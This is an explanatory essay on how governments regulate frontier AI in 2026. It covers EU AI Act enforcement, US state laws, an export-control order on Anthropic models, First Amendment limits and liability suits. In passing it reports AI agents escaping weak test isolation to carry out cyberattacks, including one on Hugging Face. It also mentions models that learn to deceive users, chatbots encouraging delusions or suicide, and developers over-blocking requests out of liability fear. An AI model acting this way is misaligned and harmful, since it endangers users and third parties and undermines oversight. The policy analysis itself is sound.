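Rules on uses apply to anyone who uses AI for a particular purpose, such as hiring or lending. They deal with the harm directly and apply whichever model someone picks. But they can also apply very broadly. Ball and Ramakrishnan's example is HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required impact assessments for "consequential" decisions. An employer who advertised a job on social media might have had to write one, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Users also can't do much about a danger that arises in training, such as a model that has learned to deceive them.

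Rules on how AI is used have faced political setbacks over the past year. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2027. In the United States, the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026).

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate large developers as organisations, the way the law regulates banks. Their sample rule covers anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI research. It could address dangers that cannot be detected from any single model's properties, such as a stolen algorithm, a saboteur on the staff, or two models that are dangerous only in combination. The cyberattacks of summer 2026 support their argument, because the attacks came from unreleased models in badly isolated tests.

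The obvious gap in the proposal is that it would exempt a small company with a dangerous model, such as a firm that spent $60 million distilling a rival's best model. Ball and Ramakrishnan also take no position on what the covered companies should have to do, so a law of this kind could require classifiers on every product or just an annual report.

Developers already make their own promises. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published policies. All twelve policies describe safeguards for models in use, nine give conditions for halting a release, and eight give conditions for halting development. The people who write these policies know the models well and can revise the rules in weeks, which a legislature can't do. But the same people decide whether the company has kept its promises, and they can weaken a policy when a competitor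 gets ahead.

### What current law requires of a model

Most current law requires developers to have a safety plan and publish it. The EU goes further. Under the text in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, the provider of a model with systemic risk must test it, including by attacking it, and must "assess and mitigate" the risks. The provider must therefore make something safer, but can choose the method.

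The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is more specific. A company that signs it defines measurable levels of risk for each danger, adds a safety margin, and promises to go ahead with a model only if the risk is acceptable. The company must also tell the Commission's AI Office which topics the model should refuse, although the code doesn't dictate the topics. The company therefore sets the standard and is the first to judge whether its model meets it. Signing is voluntary, and the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* notes that following the code isn't conclusive evidence of complying with the AI Act.

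One new EU rule does concern particular outputs. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that generate sexual images of children or sexually explicit content without consent, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced in the summer. The provider of a chatbot that behaved as Grok did in January would now face serious legal trouble in Europe.

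The Commission has been able to enforce the duties on advanced models since 2 August. It can demand information, test a model, require safeguards, and ask a provider to restrict or recall the model, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The Commission prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues". It has also opened a channel for downstream firms to report a model's provider, so the company that makes the clinic's note-taking tool could report a developer that broke the rules.

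The first test of these powers concerns how developers contain their agents. The AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the summer's attacks after deciding that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open in December or January (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). On 6 December the Commission still said that it had only asked questions and was assessing the replies.

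The companies may have a defence, because the act exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. The AI Office may also be short of staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report that found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. If the framework promises a classifier for biological weapons, the company can't quietly switch it off, though it could lawfully have promised less. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, that is 0.01% of revenue, while the EU's maximum fine of 3% would be $300 million.

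New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version legislators passed in 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul removed that ban and brought the act close to California's. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) finds the same pattern across the states, where the strictest bills failed and modest ones that mirror what companies already do became law. Illinois legislators have since passed SB 315, which adds independent audits, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

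The US executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), requires nothing of developers. The National Security Agency decides which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government up to 30 days' access before other trusted partners get the model. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) points out that this voluntary scheme still sets up much of what is needed to review models before release.

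| Law or policy | What it requires | Does it limit the model itself? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | Testing, mitigation, incident reports | Yes, in general terms; the developer chooses how | The Commission has had enforcement powers since 2 August |
| EU code of practice | Risk criteria, and no release if the risk is unacceptable | Yes, by criteria the signatory sets | Voluntary |
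| EU ban on certain sexual imagery | No systems that generate it | Yes, for specific outputs | Applies since 2 December |
| California SB 53 | A published framework that the developer follows | Only as far as the framework promises | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | A similar framework and incident reports | Only as far as the framework promises | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| US executive order of 2 June | Nothing; early access is optional | No | Signed |

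Congress could replace the state laws. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would put binding duties on large developers and, for three years, freeze state laws on how AI is built. States could still regulate its use, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) compares the draft with the state laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considers the draft the best federal proposal so far on the most advanced AI but thinks it would do more harm than good as written, because it would override so many state laws.

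### How an export law took a model offline

The June executive order states that nothing in its section on model releases authorises mandatory licensing. Ten days later, Commerce told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give foreigners access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This requirement is legally compatible with the order because that provision does not limit powers under other laws.

Commerce based its order on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. The act's regulations let officials send a company a confidential "is informed" letter saying that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security notes that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly about selling chips and chip-making equipment to China. But the law firm Greenberg Traurig knows of no earlier case in which the government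 used export controls on a particular frontier model (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

If a company releases controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil, the law treats the release as a "deemed export" to that person's country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that answering a prompt is a release, because the user never receives the weights or the source code. The Commerce Department has traditionally classed cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and it said in 2016 that potential access to a technology doesn't count as a release.

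Commerce could reply that a customer can distil the model from enough of its answers. But programmers can also, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from a finished program, and the regulations don't treat handing over the finished program as a deemed export. The Harvard Law Review essay also finds a mismatch in the letter, which cited a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries but restricted foreigners from every country.

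The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another basis for control, under which a model's individual answer might itself be controlled technology if it contained what someone needed to build a controlled item. That could cover a working design for a weapon, but it fits the June order badly because Commerce restricted the whole models and did not identify any such answers.

At least one company sued over the order on 23 June. Commerce ended the order a week later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive* (2026), so the courts may never decide whether it was lawful. The writer Shakeel Hashim, quoted in Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026), objected that the order rested on no formal test or agreed threshold for when a model is too dangerous. Without one, developers can't prepare to comply.

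### A power to block releases

On 10 June, two days before the order, Anthropic asked Congress to let the government block or delay dangerous models. According to Quartz (2026), the company's proposal covers biological weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control, and AI that speeds up AI development. It would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, from companies with either $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending. Developers would have to submit to independent tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that the company opposed overriding state laws unless the federal law was at least as strong as its own proposal.

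The draft bill that Politico published on 16 October disappointed some people who had welcomed that framework. Anthropic had been circulating it confidentially in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, The Next Web reported that month in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. It would not have required outside evaluators to have a licence, and it would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

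A hearing would have been useful in June. Commerce would have had to present Amazon's findings to a judge, and Anthropic could have shown that weaker models found the same flaws. But the "imminent" standard is too strict. A model might help someone start work on a pathogen that takes two years to make. When the model was released, no attack would be imminent, and by the time one was, blocking the model would achieve very little. Congress could keep the hearing but lower the standard, for instance to a substantial risk of mass casualties that the developer's safeguards don't adequately reduce.

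### When a rule restricts speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution restrains governments, so a developer is free to train its own model to refuse almost anything. Constitutional problems arise when a law requires the refusal or officials threaten a company to get it. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials can't coerce private parties into suppressing speech on the government's behalf.

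In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not model weights, which instruct a machine and which nobody can read as ideas. Their main precedent is *Bernstein*, a nonbinding 1990s decision about an encryption program, in which an appeals court treated human-readable code as expression but declined to say the same of machine code. Mark and Scher also think the First Amendment probably protects text that people produce with a model as their own speech, and that readers have a right to receive it. On that view, an American law that barred AI software from writing protest flyers would be no less open to a First Amendment challenge than a law against the flyers themselves.

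They favour government approval before powerful models are released, and the claim that weights aren't speech suits that policy. A court might not accept that claim. Paper and ink aren't speech either, but in 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a special Minnesota tax on them because the burden fell on newspapers. Banning the release of weights similarly stops people from producing a great deal of protected text.

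The government's legal burden depends on the kind of rule. To ban outputs because of their content, it normally needs a compelling reason and must restrict no more speech than necessary. A ban on mocking the president would fail, but a narrow ban on detailed instructions for nerve agents might well survive. Even a rule on sexual images of children needs careful drafting, because in 2002 the Supreme Court struck down a ban on virtual images made without real children, though the law can still forbid obscene ones.

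Requiring approval before release is a prior restraint, meaning that it stops speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly, go to court promptly and bear the burden of proof. Mark and Scher expect courts to accept an approval scheme for AI models if its procedures are adequate. Classifying AI research as secret would be much harder to defend, because the government would have to prove that publication posed a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" danger. Anthropic's October draft comes close to that standard, which would make it fairly safe in court but hard to use.

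Courts are increasingly unwilling to find large new powers in old statutes, and Mark and Scher conclude that an agency would need new legislation from Congress before it could license models. They worry that even with that legislation, the ordinary process of writing agency rules would be too slow for AI.

### Suing after the harm

A government can also let developers choose their own controls and hold them liable for harm. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, October 2026) reports that the states allege the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. They say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI points to its protections for young users and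 says it wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies.

Legislators don't have to decide in advance how a chatbot should answer a suicidal teenager. The developer knows the most about its safeguards and has a reason to find the cheapest ones that work. A court can then examine the actual conversation, with the context that a general rule lacks.

The states will still have to prove their allegations, and it is hard to show that a different answer would have changed what a distressed person did. Causation may be easier to prove in California's suit of 16 November. According to the Los Angeles Times (November 2026), the state alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, and nobody disputes that OpenAI's agents carried it out.

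Liability is weakest against the largest harms. If a company worth $100 billion caused $2 trillion of damage, it could pay for at most 5% of it, so the threat of a lawsuit would reflect only a small part of the danger. Victims of an epidemic might also never find out which model had helped cause it.

It also tends to push developers towards blocking too much, because people who suffer harm sue and people who are needlessly refused mostly don't. In the earlier scam email example, a developer that counted the whole loss to an innocent user would block when the chance of bad intent passed about 9%. If it counted only a tenth of that loss, because blocked users rarely cost it anything, it would start blocking at about 1%.

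Developers disagree about how much liability they should face. Fortune (2026) describes two rival bills in Illinois, one backed by Anthropic and the other by OpenAI. The bill Anthropic backed would require public safety and child protection plans and create some liability for harm to children. An Anthropic official criticized the bill OpenAI backed, saying that good legislation shouldn't be a "get-out-of-jail-free card".

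### A supplier's limits on the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War tests whether a company's controls can bind the government. The department refused Anthropic's limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, then labelled the company a supply-chain risk.

The courts have split. Anthropic won a preliminary ruling in California on 26 March, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). In August a federal court there ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, published that month by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

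The government reasonably argues that elected officials, not a supplier, should decide how the armed forces use lawful tools. A commander can't plan around a system that might refuse an order halfway through an operation. Anthropic argues that a seller may decide what it sells. If the department dislikes the terms, it can buy another model without labeling the company a security risk.

The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. That reasoning could apply to any developer that hosts its model, because classifiers, account monitoring and recalls all depend on the same ability. The Commerce Department relied on that ability in June, expecting Anthropic to cut off foreign users within hours.

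A contract could deal with part of the problem by fixing the model version and requiring notice before any change. The department could also run a copy on its own machines, which would prevent the supplier from switching it off remotely. Refusals trained into the weights would remain unless the department had the right to retrain the model, and negotiating that right would restart the argument about mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.
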